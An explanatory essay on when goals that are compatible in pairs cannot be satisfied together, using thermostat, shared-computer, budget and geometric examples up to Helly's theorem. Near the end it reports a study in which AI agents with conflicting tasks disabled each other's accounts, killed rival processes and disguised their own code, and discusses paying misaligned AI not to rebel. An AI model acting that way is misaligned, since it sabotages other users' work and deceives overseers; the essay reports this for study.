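# When goals that are compatible in pairs cannot be satisfied together

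## What it means for goals to be compatible

Two goals are compatible when at least one outcome satisfies both well enough. The idea appears in optimization, voting theory, automated planning and, more recently, research on AI systems that take instructions from several people at once. Two goals may each be compatible with a third but not with each other. Even if every pair in a set of three or more goals is compatible, there may be no outcome that satisfies them all well enough.

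In AI safety, the problem is related to the question of whom a system serves. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, pointed out that most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with one person delegating to one system. They doubted that this arrangement would last, because once somebody can delegate tasks to a powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. They call each party a "stakeholder", which can be a single person or an institution united enough that a system can model it as one person. They did not specify how united an institution must be. Serving many people at once has since become a practical matter. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models as assistants shared by several users, and found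 that even frontier models often failed to keep their priorities stable when the users' objectives conflicted.

### Losses, tolerances and the cost of agreeing

Three housemates share a thermostat. Ana is at home until mid-afternoon and then leaves for a late shift, Ben sleeps until noon, and Cleo is out in the middle of the day. The thermostat has five programmes, and the house can run only one. These programmes are the feasible outcomes, meaning those that could actually happen. Each housemate is a stakeholder, meaning a person, group or AI system whose objective somebody has decided to take into account. An objective, or "goal" in everyday language, is a function that gives every possible outcome a score.

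Raw scores are awkward to compare, so it helps to turn them into losses. A loss is how far an outcome falls short of the best that one objective could get, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

loss_i(x) = (best score for i − score of x for i) / (best score for i − worst score for i)

Here 0 stands for a housemate's favourite among the five programmes and 1 for an unheated house. The numbers are invented.

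| Programme | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Largest loss | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Midday | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Evening | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Lukewarm all day | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Lukewarm, off at noon | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

A programme has loss 0 for Ana if it is the best one available to her, even if the boiler is so weak that she would be cold under every programme. Losses defined this way measure the conflict between goals and exclude any hardship common to all the outcomes. Using them also requires us to assume that a loss of 0.3 is a comparable amount of discomfort for Ana and for Ben, and no formula removes that assumption.

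Now suppose each housemate will put up with a loss of at most ε, the tolerance. The feasible outcomes within that limit make up a stakeholder's acceptable set. At ε = 0.3 Ana accepts Morning and Midday, Ben accepts Midday and Evening, and Cleo accepts Morning and Evening. The compatibility cost of two objectives is the smallest tolerance at which their acceptable sets share an outcome:

c(i, j) = the minimum, over all outcomes x, of the larger of loss_i(x) and loss_j(x)

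For each pair of housemates, we take the larger of their two losses under each programme and pick the programme where that number is smallest. For Ana and Ben the numbers are 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, so the smallest is 0.3, at Midday. For Ana and Cleo the smallest is 0.1, at Morning, and for Ben and Cleo it is also 0.1, at Evening.

The extension to a group G only changes who goes into the comparison:

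c(G) = the minimum, over all outcomes x, of the largest loss_i(x) among the members i of G

For all three housemates, this is 0.6, the smallest entry in the "largest loss" column, for Lukewarm all day. That is twice what the worst pair needs.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, use the same construction for a different purpose. Their group members are situations that a controller cannot tell apart, and the controller has to pick one response strategy for all of them. They call a member's loss "regret" and the group's cost its "margin". In both settings, a group has an outcome acceptable to every member at tolerance ε exactly when its cost is at most ε. Removing a member never raises the cost, so a group's cost is at least that of its highest-cost pair.

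Objectives are pairwise compatible at a given tolerance when every two of them share an acceptable outcome, which may differ from pair to pair. They are jointly compatible when a single outcome is acceptable to all of them. At a tolerance of 0.3, the housemates are pairwise compatible (Morning, Midday and Evening each suit one pair) but not jointly compatible.

Whether goals are compatible can depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the housemates rotate Morning, Midday and Evening week by week, and judge the result by their average loss. Equal turns give Ana 0.33, Ben 0.40 and Cleo 0.30, which is far better than being lukewarm all the time. Adjusting the shares can reduce the largest loss to about 0.35, but no lower. The rota therefore nearly halves the smallest tolerance at which all three can agree, but they still cannot agree at a tolerance of 0.3.

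A minimal conflict set is a group of objectives that is not jointly compatible but becomes so when any one member is removed. With the five programmes and a tolerance of 0.3, all three housemates together form one. At 0.2 the minimal conflict set is just Ana and Ben, who conflict with or without Cleo. Researchers in AI planning, where software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches given goals, call the same thing a minimal unsolvable subset. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, so those two goals conflict, and shopping is not part of the conflict. A minimal correction set is a smallest set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, which here means dropping either dinner or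 the match. In general, a correction set must include at least one goal from every minimal conflict set. The number of minimal conflict sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so it is not always feasible to list them all, but Helly's theorem limits their size when the acceptable sets have a suitable shape.

### Pareto optimality and scalarization

Pareto optimality, the usual concept for discussing several objectives at once, is older than these ideas about compatibility and is about a different question. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no feasible alternative improves it for one objective without making it worse for another. "Lukewarm, off at noon" is not Pareto optimal, because leaving the heating on at noon helps Ana and Ben and makes no difference to Cleo, who is out. "Lukewarm all day" therefore dominates it. The other four programmes are Pareto optimal, and their rows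 of losses form the Pareto front.

A Pareto optimal outcome can still be bad for someone, as Evening is for Ana, whose loss is 0.9. If every objective has a positive weight, the outcome with the smallest weighted total loss is Pareto optimal, because any outcome that dominated it would have a smaller total. A finite list of outcomes always has a smallest total, so it always has a Pareto optimal outcome, however much the goals conflict, though an infinite set may have none. Saying that goals fail to compose therefore means that no outcome is within everyone's tolerance, not that no Pareto optimal outcome exists. Han, Jerrett and Anshelevich (2022) similarly point out in *Optimizing Multiple Simultaneous Objectives for Voting and Facility Location* that methods for computing the Pareto optimal set generally leave open whether any solution in it is good for all the objectives.

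The recipe with the weights is an example of scalarization, which combines several objectives into one number so that ordinary optimization methods can work on it. With equal weights, Morning and Evening tie at 1.0. Giving Ana slightly more weight makes Morning the choice, and giving Ben slightly more makes it Evening.

Lukewarm all day never wins, whatever the weights. The reason is in the rota: the average of Morning, Midday and Evening is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.30, lower than Lukewarm's losses in every column. So the average of those three weighted sums is always below Lukewarm's, and at least one of the three must beat it. This is awkward, because among the five programmes Lukewarm all day is the one with the lowest cost for the group. (If the rota itself were on the list, it would dominate Lukewarm and the awkwardness would go away.)

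It is also well known that weighted sums cannot in general produce every point on the front. Bachtler (2026) notes this in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, a collection of results that the field had long used without full proofs, and names two methods that people use to find the remaining points. One minimizes a single objective while capping the others. For example, minimizing Ana's loss with Ben's capped at 0.5 and Cleo's at 0.6 gives Lukewarm all day. The other, Tchebycheff scalarization, minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable scores. With equal weights, that is exactly the compatibility cost.

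The choice of scalarization therefore matters for a shared assistant. Yang and colleagues describe their assistant's task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities over the actions that a policy permits. When a chief executive and an engineer give conflicting instructions, the higher-ranking user gets more weight. When the assistant schedules a meeting, all users have equal weight, but the slot must first suit every required attendee. That requirement is a test of joint compatibility with zero tolerance, and the weighted sum is used only to choose among the slots that pass.

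### Other uses of the word

Writers use "compatible" in different senses. *Multi-agent Path Planning and Network Flow* (2012) uses the strictest, in which two objectives are compatible only if one solution can be best for both, a tolerance of zero. By that standard, every pair of its routing objectives is incompatible. But the standard is harsh. On one of the graphs in the proof, the two best trade-offs score (2, 8) and (3, 6), where lower is better. The route plan that scores (2, 8) is best on the first objective and within a factor of 4/3 of the best on the second, which many people would call compatible.

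Han and Anshelevich (2025), in *Compatibility of Max and Sum Objectives for Committee Selection and k-Facility Location*, define compatibility approximately. Two objectives are α-compatible if there is always a solution within a factor α of the best possible on both. They study the choice of a fixed-size committee, with voters and candidates as points in a space where distance stands for disagreement. A voter may care about the total distance to all the members or only about the farthest one, and a committee may be judged by the sum over voters or only by the worst-off voter, which makes four objectives. The committee that minimizes the total of all the distances is within a factor of 3 of the best possible on all four at once, so any two are 3-compatible. Individual pairs have smaller factors; the two objectives that consider only the worst-off voter, for example, are 2-compatible. But if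 each voter cares only about the distance to the nearest member, the factor for the sum over voters and the worst-off voter can be arbitrarily large.

The factor α differs from the compatibility cost in two ways. First, α is a ratio and the compatibility cost is a difference, so α − 1 is the excess as a share of the best attainable value (and is undefined if that value is zero). Second, and more importantly, α is a worst-case guarantee that holds for every possible arrangement of voters and candidates, whereas the compatibility cost of 0.3 for Ana and Ben applies to one household with one thermostat.

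Han and colleagues had earlier studied the choice of a single site for a facility, with objectives such as minimising the total distance and the maximum distance to its users. Take the site with the smallest maximum distance, and let r be the ratio of its total distance to the smallest possible total. They prove, essentially from the triangle inequality, that the site with the smallest total has a maximum distance at most 2 + 1/r times the smallest possible maximum. The first site therefore serves both objectives well when r is small, and the second is the better compromise when r is large. The worst case is r = 2 + 1/r, which gives r = 1 + √2, so one of the two sites always keeps both distances within a factor of about 2.41 of their smallest possible values. In general, no better guarantee is possible for two objectives of this family. For three objectives they prove a guarantee of about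 2.62, which rises towards 3 as more objectives are added.

Compatibility can also be defined statistically. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measures the compatibility of two training objectives for a language model by how strongly their scores correlate and how often they favour different responses. These measures describe overall tendencies. Two objectives can give most responses different scores and still both rate one response highly, so a low correlation does not by itself rule out an outcome that is acceptable under both.

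Critch and Krueger found "aligned" hard to define for a system with many stakeholders. They thought "misaligned" might be easier to agree on, since nearly everyone would reject certain outcomes, above all human extinction. But people can agree on what to reject and still have no option they all accept. Ana, Ben and Cleo all reject an unheated house, yet at tolerance 0.3 no option is acceptable to all three. Critch and Krueger also proposed that an AI system might look for plans that all stakeholders can accept even though their values and beliefs differ, which is closer to the idea of an acceptable set.

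### Two different questions

With tolerances in place, the difficulty with three goals splits into two questions:

- If A and B are each compatible with C, are they compatible with each other?
- If every pair is compatible, is the group?

The housemates example shows that the answer to both questions is no, though at different tolerances. At 0.2, Cleo can agree with Ana on Morning and with Ben on Evening, but no programme is acceptable to both Ana and Ben. At 0.3, Midday becomes acceptable to Ben, so he and Ana can agree on it. Every pair can then agree on a programme, but no programme is acceptable to all three. From 0.6 upwards, all three accept Lukewarm.

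The two failures cannot happen to the same three stakeholders at the same tolerance, because the second requires every pair to be compatible, and a clash between Ana and Ben rules that out. They also call for different checks. A company that compares each of 20 departments with head office makes 20 comparisons and leaves 190 pairs of departments unchecked. Checking those pairs would reveal any clash between two departments, but it would not reveal the failure at 0.3, in which every pair is compatible. The same failure occurs when an assistant finds a slot for two colleagues and then learns that the third can only come at another time, even though the third could have met either of them alone.

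Li and Shen give a simple example. Their controller can ask for clarification, decline or assist, and it faces three situations. Each response is perfect in two of the situations and as bad as possible in the third. Every pair of situations therefore shares a perfect response, but the lowest expected loss the controller can guarantee across all three, even by choosing at random, is 1/3. Li and Shen constructed this example by hand. When they searched scored responses from a real language model for a similar conflict, they found a candidate, but the conflict disappeared in fresh checks. The example shows that such conflicts are possible, but how often they occur outside constructed examples is much less clear.

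## Why two goals that suit a third can oppose each other

Goals A and B can each be compatible with C and still conflict with each other, as the housemates example shows. Reconciling A and B can be many times harder than reconciling either with C.

Suppose three stakeholders share the running time of one computer. A and B each want as much time as they can get. If A gets a share a of the time, A's loss is 1 − a, and the same formula applies to B. C has one job that needs 1% of the time. C's loss is 0 if it gets at least that much and 1 if it gets less, because the job then does not finish.

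| Group | Best division (A / B / C) | Compatibility cost |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 99% / 0% / 1% | 0.01 |
| B and C | 0% / 99% / 1% | 0.01 |
| A and B | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 49.5% / 49.5% / 1% | 0.505 |

C takes only 1%, which leaves almost everything for either A or B alone. A and B together can do no better than half each, and C's job then takes another half a percentage point from each of them. (Treating C's job as all-or-nothing keeps the numbers round. If C's loss fell steadily from 1 to 0 as its share rose to 1%, the loss would be about 0.0099 for each pair that includes C and about 0.5025 for the whole group.) Adding a fourth or fifth stakeholder like A would increase the group's loss further.

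Compatibility cost is not a distance between goals, even though it is never negative and is the same in both directions. A distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the direct route from A to B is never longer than the route through C. Here that would require 0.5 ≤ 0.01 + 0.01, but the left side is 25 times the right. We can make that ratio as large as we like by shrinking C's job. If it takes a millionth of the computer's time, the costs between C and each of the other two goals are almost zero, while the cost between A and B is still 0.5. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, we know without measuring that they are within two miles of each other. Compatibility with C gives no such limit for A and B, so anyone who hopes to save effort by sorting stakeholders into clusters still has to compare A and B directly.

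### Three ways it happens

In the computer example, C is easily satiated, since it gains nothing beyond a small amount of the resource. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a similar case on a very large scale, in which digital minds get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Giving everything to one side could be dire for the other. But giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans is about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants to maximize total welfare. They guess that it may also be over 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective, since digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. On those figures, the two sides have a compatibility cost of at most about 0.1. If there were a second population of digital minds, and each population wanted to fill the world with its own kind, each could agree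 to that split with humanity, but the two would still have to fight over or halve the other 99.99%.

C may instead be indifferent to the matter on which A and B differ. In *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay on whether people with different moral views could reach a very good future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine two people who agree that worship is important but worship different gods, and a third who mostly cares about the environment. They expect larger gains from a deal between the environmentalist and either worshipper than from one between the two worshippers, even though the worshippers' values look more alike. Suppose a town can afford only one temple, which must be dedicated to a single god, and each worshipper's loss is 0 if the temple is dedicated to their god and 1 if it is not. The environmentalist and either worshipper can agree on a dedication with no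 loss to either of them, but any dedication leaves at least one of the two worshippers with a loss of 1, the highest possible.

Indifference and satiation have different effects when demands grow. If C's computing job came to take 40% of the time, the loss from combining it with A would rise from 0.01 to 0.4. Pleasing the environmentalist would still require no sacrifice however large the temple became, as long as it spared the woods.

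The third cause is that A and B may each want exclusive possession of the same thing. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway or the beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beachfront 2, with a penalty if both choose the same road. Only one car can have the motorway to itself, so the best average they can achieve is 4. Either car would be compatible with a third car whose passenger prefers the beachfront, but the two conflict with each other because their objectives are so similar.

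Wants for exclusive possession are harder to reconcile than wants for a larger share. A and B can at least split the computer's time equally, but if two collectors want the only copy of a book, the cost is 1. It falls to 0.5 if a lottery or taking turns counts as an outcome. Abundance does not always help either. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rival has, and only one of the two can be ahead, however many galaxies there are.

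### When cheapness does carry over

Two goals that are each compatible with a third are also roughly compatible with each other when each stakeholder has one ideal point in ordinary space, every point is available, and loss is the distance from the ideal. Suppose three villages along a road need a shared bus stop, with A at 0 km, C at 2 km and B at 4 km. A and C can meet at 1 km, and B and C at 3 km, so each village in those pairs has a loss of 1 km. A and B can meet at 2 km, where each has a loss of 2 km.

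The best compromise between two ideal points is the midpoint, which gives each goal a loss of half the distance between them. Any other stop gives at least one goal a loss at least that large, because the distances from a stop to the two points add up to at least the whole distance. So if A and C can agree with a loss of at most ε each, their ideals are at most 2ε apart. If the same holds for C and B, then A and B are at most 4ε apart and can agree with a loss of at most 2ε each. By the same reasoning, if the neighbors in a chain of k links can agree with a loss of at most ε each, the two ends can agree with a loss of at most kε each. This guarantee weakens as the chain gets longer. With losses scaled from 0 to 1, ten links of 0.05 guarantee only that the ends can agree with a loss of at most 0.5 each.

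The midpoint has to be available. If the stop can only be put in certain places, A and B can still use the spot that suits A and C, but B may then be up to 3ε from it.

The computer example breaks the rule because C has a huge range of favourite outcomes, whereas a village has only one favourite spot. C is equally satisfied by every division of the computer that leaves it 1%. A's favourite division is right beside one end of that range, and B's is right beside the other. Similarly, Russia borders both Norway and North Korea, though those two countries are far apart.

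We can make this exact. Let x be an outcome that suits A and C at tolerance ε, and y one that suits B and C. Both lie in C's acceptable set. Call w the width of that set, the largest distance between any two outcomes in it. The halfway point between x and y is at most w/2 from each. If halfway points are available and no loss changes faster than distance does, then

c(A, B) ≤ ε + w/2

For the villages, C's acceptable set is everything within ε of its ideal point, so w is 2ε and the bound is 2ε, as before. For the computer, let the distance between two divisions be the share of time that changes hands. C's acceptable set is then 0.99 wide, and the bound is 0.01 + 0.495 = 0.505. This is also the cost for all three in the table, because C accepts the halfway division too. Agreement with C therefore implies agreement between A and B only when C's acceptable set is narrow. If C is satiated or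 indifferent, the set is wide, and agreement with C tells us almost nothing about whether A and B agree with each other.

Sourbut and colleagues use a measure of agreement that respects the triangle inequality. They shift and rescale two players' utility functions to a standard form and score agreement by the distance between the results, from 1 for identical preferences to 0 for opposite ones. Nobody can score close to 1 with two opposites, because if A and B score 0 with each other, C must score 0.5 or less with at least one of them. A completely indifferent C scores exactly 0.5 with both. The measure therefore avoids the false inference that two goals compatible with a third must be compatible with each other, but it counts an indifferent stakeholder as only half aligned, even though that stakeholder would not oppose anyone.

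### Compromise through trade

Several writers have argued that people with very different values could each get much more of what they want by trading. If so, the clash between A and B might just be due to poor bargaining.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two factions racing to build the AI that will decide the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wild habitats. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about diversity and large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species.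 Tomasik estimates that this compromise would guarantee each side a value of about 60.

The bargain reduces each side's loss from 0.5 to about 0.4, so both gain but remain far from satisfied. Unequal power can leave the weaker side even further from satisfied. Tomasik also works through a case in which the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning, using a standard bargaining rule that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The ecologists end up with about 88 and the welfarists with about 34, which is more than the 20 the welfarists could expect from a fight but still a loss of 0.66. A deal can benefit everyone and still satisfy hardly anyone because gains from trade are measured against having no deal, while compatibility is measured against the best a stakeholder could get.

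Trade brings losses close to zero in more special circumstances. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, most people want a future that fits common-sense ethics, and a smaller group wants the largest possible total of welfare. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, and both get nearly everything they hoped for. The split works because one galaxy is enough for the majority, whereas the minority's view is linear in resources, meaning that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good.

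A pair has a low cost if at least one member is easily satisfied. Tomasik makes a similar point about insurance, which benefits both sides even though only the customer minds the risk. In the computer example, if B needed just 10% of the time, A and B would have a cost of 0.1, however greedy A was. The cost is high only when both members are greedy, and C's modest needs don't lower it for A and B.

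Two linear parties can still gain from trade if they value different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that groups may care about different kinds of natural resource or different locations, differ in how soon they want things, or have different attitudes to risk. In Tomasik's example, one faction makes paperclips and needs planets for their iron and carbon, while another runs simulations of happy lives and needs stars for their energy. Suppose A draws 80% of its value from the stars and 20% from the planets, and B the reverse. If A takes all the stars and B all the planets, each has a loss of 0.2. With weights of 60% and 40%, the same trade leaves each with a loss of 0.4. With equal weights, the loss is 0.5 and neither party gains from the trade.

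A and B are in that position with the computer. Their shares cannot add up to more than 1, so one of them gets half or less under any contract. If all three start with a third of the time, C can give up nearly all of its share at no loss to itself, which reduces the losses of A and B from 0.67 to 0.505 each. After that, they have nothing left to exchange. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that when values are completely mutually exclusive and nobody minds risk, a guaranteed split is worth no more than the equivalent gamble. For an agent with increasing returns, the split is worth less. If value grows with the square of the resource, half the resource brings only a quarter of the value, a loss of 0.75, and the agent would rather toss a coin for everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

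A better hope for linear views is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "hybrid good", something that serves both views with the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might build a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. Tomasik's example is a staple with room for paperclips inside. In the computer example, a hybrid program that gave A and B each a fraction h of the value of their own programs would leave each with a loss of 1 − h, which is better than splitting the time whenever h is above one half. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids will do much for linear views, because if each view has a very particular idea of the best use of resources, a mixture is likely to be poor by both standards. Their guess about h is plausible, but they offer no way to estimate h.

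### Appetites that grow and deals that fail

A stakeholder who resembles C today may not always do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people have some wants that a modest income can satisfy and others where the returns diminish slowly or not at all. They write this as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where f flattens out as x grows, while each extra unit of y adds the same value. A poor person spends mainly on x and is easy to satisfy. A very rich person has all the x they want and competes for y. The desire for y need not be altruistic, since somebody might want to collect galaxies, or think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000. So the same people might reach a good bargain now but find it much harder to reach one once they are rich.

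Similarly, two moral views may both put curing easy diseases first and ending extreme poverty second, but then conflict because the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* gives an example about AI. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, and others hope for worthy successors who are radically different from us. Both groups want to prevent a catastrophe, which is goal C in this case, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

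The parties may miss a good deal even where one exists, so C may not get its 1% even though the others would give up little to provide it. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats, in which one side extorts another by promising to create something the other hates. Suppose carried-out threats use up 1% of all resources. On a view that weighs good and bad equally, this lowers the value of the future by at most two percentage points. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good ones, the worst threats make the whole future worse than nothing. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a view that nobody powerful holds has nobody to bargain for it. Majority rule can also prevent a deal, since a majority may ban something that matters little to it but a lot to a minority.

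Tomasik adds that the sides may disagree about who would win a fight, and that offering money for a sacred value tends to make people less willing to give it up. Checking that everyone keeps their word is also hard, and may be impossible over cosmic distances. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful because superintelligent AI might make contracts unbreakable and negotiation take almost no time or effort. But an unbreakable contract only helps people reach outcomes that are already possible, so A and B would still have half the computer each.

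### AI systems that serve different people

The same pattern can arise between AI systems that each suit the people they work for. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) describes four agents that must deliver medical aid together after an earthquake, one each for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company. The agents share that aim and must respect common values such as protecting life, but each must also follow its own user's preferences. Each user's preferences may be compatible with delivering aid, yet both governments could want the only helicopter first.

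Sourbut and colleagues prove a related result. Even when two agents are perfectly competent and perfectly aligned with the people they act for, those people can do arbitrarily badly at the only equilibrium, which is the only pair of strategies from which neither agent would gain by deviating alone. "Badly" here means compared with the best outcome available, so the agents may be missing a good compromise. Better coordination could fix that, but not a conflict like the one between A and B.

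Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a staged conflict over exclusive possession, in which three copies of the same model each had to move the same piece of server software to a different programming language. At first no copy knew about the others. Each instruction would have been harmless on its own, but together they led the agents to disable one another's accounts, run scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguise their own code as a rival's. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Since the researchers built the conflict into the task, these figures show how agents handle incompatible goals, not how often they will have them. The goals also remain incompatible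 after a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) concludes more broadly that alignment "does not generally compose" from single systems to groups. Some of the evidence is about other mechanisms. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, found that conformity can push a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each would take by default. Großmann acknowledges that the studies define alignment in different ways, and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The computer example doesn't depend on this evidence, but it supports only the narrower claim that two systems can suit the same people without suiting each other.

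One response is to build AI systems that resemble C. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that they would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If such a system were misaligned, it would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion, so people could often pay it not to rebel. Systems that are easily satisfied should also be easier to reconcile with one another, because a damaging clash over a shared resource occurs only when both parties want a lot of it.

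Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar proposal for unintended preferences that a system already has, such as a wish for high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers would satisfy these preferences as long as they did not catch the system behaving dangerously. The danger is that a system can have both modest and ambitious preferences. If modest preferences make up 90% of its motivation and ambitious ones 10%, satisfying the modest ones leaves the ambitious ones to determine what the system does, although it would still have a lot to lose if developers caught it behaving dangerously.

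## When every pair has a common outcome and the group has none

If every two members of a group have an outcome they both accept, whether some outcome suits everyone depends on the shape of each member's set of acceptable outcomes and on how many separate numbers the group has to choose.

### Choosing one number

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo give up on timed programmes and keep the house at one temperature all day. Ana accepts anything from 18 to 21 degrees, Ben 20 to 24 and Cleo 19 to 22. Each of them accepts an interval of temperatures, as we would expect from anyone who has a favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it (economists call such preferences single-peaked). Each pair of intervals overlaps, and all three contain the range from 20 to 21.

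The same would happen with a thousand housemates. *Voting in Agreeable Societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) gives a short proof. Let L be the largest left end and R the smallest right end. Here L is 20, Ben's lowest temperature, and R is 21, Ana's highest. Ben's interval overlaps Ana's, so it cannot start after hers ends, which means L ≤ R. Every interval starts at L or lower and ends at R or higher, so it contains everything from L to R. The proof also works for a thermostat with only a few settings, as long as each pair can agree on one of those settings.

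A developer who divides traffic between two versions of a chatbot also has only one number to choose, the share of conversations sent to the stricter version. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives an example in which the strict version answers 0.2% of risky prompts harmfully and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while the lenient version answers 1% harmfully and refuses 2%. A safety team will tolerate harmful replies to 0.5% of risky prompts, so it accepts any mixture that sends at least 62.5% of conversations to the strict version. A hospital will tolerate refusals of 9% of harmless requests, so it accepts any share up to 70%. These two can agree on a share between 62.5% and 70%, but then a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%, which requires at least 87.5%. No mixture suits all three, because none suits both the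 hospital and the regulator. When there is only one number to choose, a group with no common outcome always contains a pair with none.

### Choosing two numbers

When the choice involves two numbers, a common outcome for every pair no longer guarantees one for the whole group. Suppose a town divides its budget among a stadium, a road and a museum, and each of three councillors refuses to fund a different one. Any two councillors can agree to put all the money into the project neither opposes, but the three together rule out every project. Only two numbers need choosing, because the third share is whatever remains. The possible divisions form a triangle, with each corner representing the whole budget going to one project. The divisions each councillor accepts form one side of the triangle. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three.

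The same thing can happen when stakeholders are less stubborn. The housemates' rota also has two numbers to choose, because the shares of Morning, Midday and Evening add up to 1. At a tolerance of 0.3, every pair of housemates could agree, but all three together could not.

The gap between pairs and groups can also be much wider. Suppose 100 stakeholders must choose two numbers, x and y, and stakeholder number k accepts only the points on the line

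y = kx − k²

Stakeholders 3 and 5 can agree on the point (8, 15), and in general stakeholders j and k can agree on (j + k, jk), so all 4,950 pairs have a common outcome. Stakeholder k accepts a point (x, y) exactly when k² − xk + y = 0. For any given point, this is a quadratic equation in k and has at most two solutions, so no outcome satisfies more than two of the 100 stakeholders.

The example works with any 100 lines if no two are parallel and no three pass through the same point. The lines can even be strips, with each stakeholder tolerating small deviations, if the strips are thin enough. Checking every pair in this group would reveal no conflict, even though none of the 161,700 triples can agree.

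### Helly's theorem

If the acceptable sets are convex, Helly's theorem gives the exact size of the groups we have to check. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Disks, triangles and lines are convex, but rings and crescents are not. The theorem says that for any finite collection of at least d + 1 convex sets in d dimensions, if every d + 1 of them have a common point, then a single point lies in all of them. So it is enough to check pairs on a line, triples in a plane and groups of four in three dimensions. Eduard Helly proved the theorem in 1913, but Johann Radon was the first to publish it, in 1921.

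The plane shows how the proof works. Take four stakeholders with convex acceptable sets, and suppose every three of them can agree. Let p₁ be a point that everyone accepts except perhaps stakeholder 1, p₂ a point that everyone accepts except perhaps stakeholder 2, and so on. Four points in a plane can lie in only two ways:

- One of them, say p₄, lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. Stakeholder 4 accepts p₁, p₂ and p₃, and therefore the whole triangle, including p₄. Everyone else accepts p₄ already.
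- The points form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Say one diagonal runs from p₁ to p₂ and the other from p₃ to p₄. Stakeholders 3 and 4 accept both ends of the first diagonal, so they accept all of it, and stakeholders 1 and 2 accept all of the other. Everyone accepts the crossing point.

With five stakeholders, we can merge two into one who accepts only what both accept. Any four of the original five can agree, so any three of the resulting four can too. The same argument then applies to those four. Larger groups follow in the same way.

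This is why the number of stakeholders doesn't matter. The argument only needs enough points that some must lie between the others. Three points are enough on a line, because one always lies between the other two. A plane requires four, and d dimensions require d + 2.

The theorem implies that a minimal conflict set has at most d + 1 members. If a thousand stakeholders with convex acceptable sets cannot agree on two numbers, then some two or three of them already cannot. The others may also have conflicts of their own. If the acceptable sets are convex at every tolerance, the theorem also implies that a large group's compatibility cost equals that of its worst subgroup of d + 1. For a single number, this is the compatibility cost of the worst pair.

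The limit of d + 1 cannot be lowered in general. If four councillors each veto a different one of four projects, any three of them can agree but all four cannot. Here d is 3, because four projects give three independent numbers. Similarly, with twenty projects and twenty councillors, any nineteen can agree but all twenty cannot.

### Mixtures of AI systems

Teh and Goldberg apply Helly's theorem to a developer who has m versions of a system and sends each request to one of them at random. The shares of requests sent to each version add up to 100%, so m − 1 independent numbers describe a mixture. Each stakeholder sets a minimum standard for average performance, and so accepts all the mixtures on one side of a flat boundary. If no mixture suits everyone, some group of at most m stakeholders has no acceptable mixture in common.

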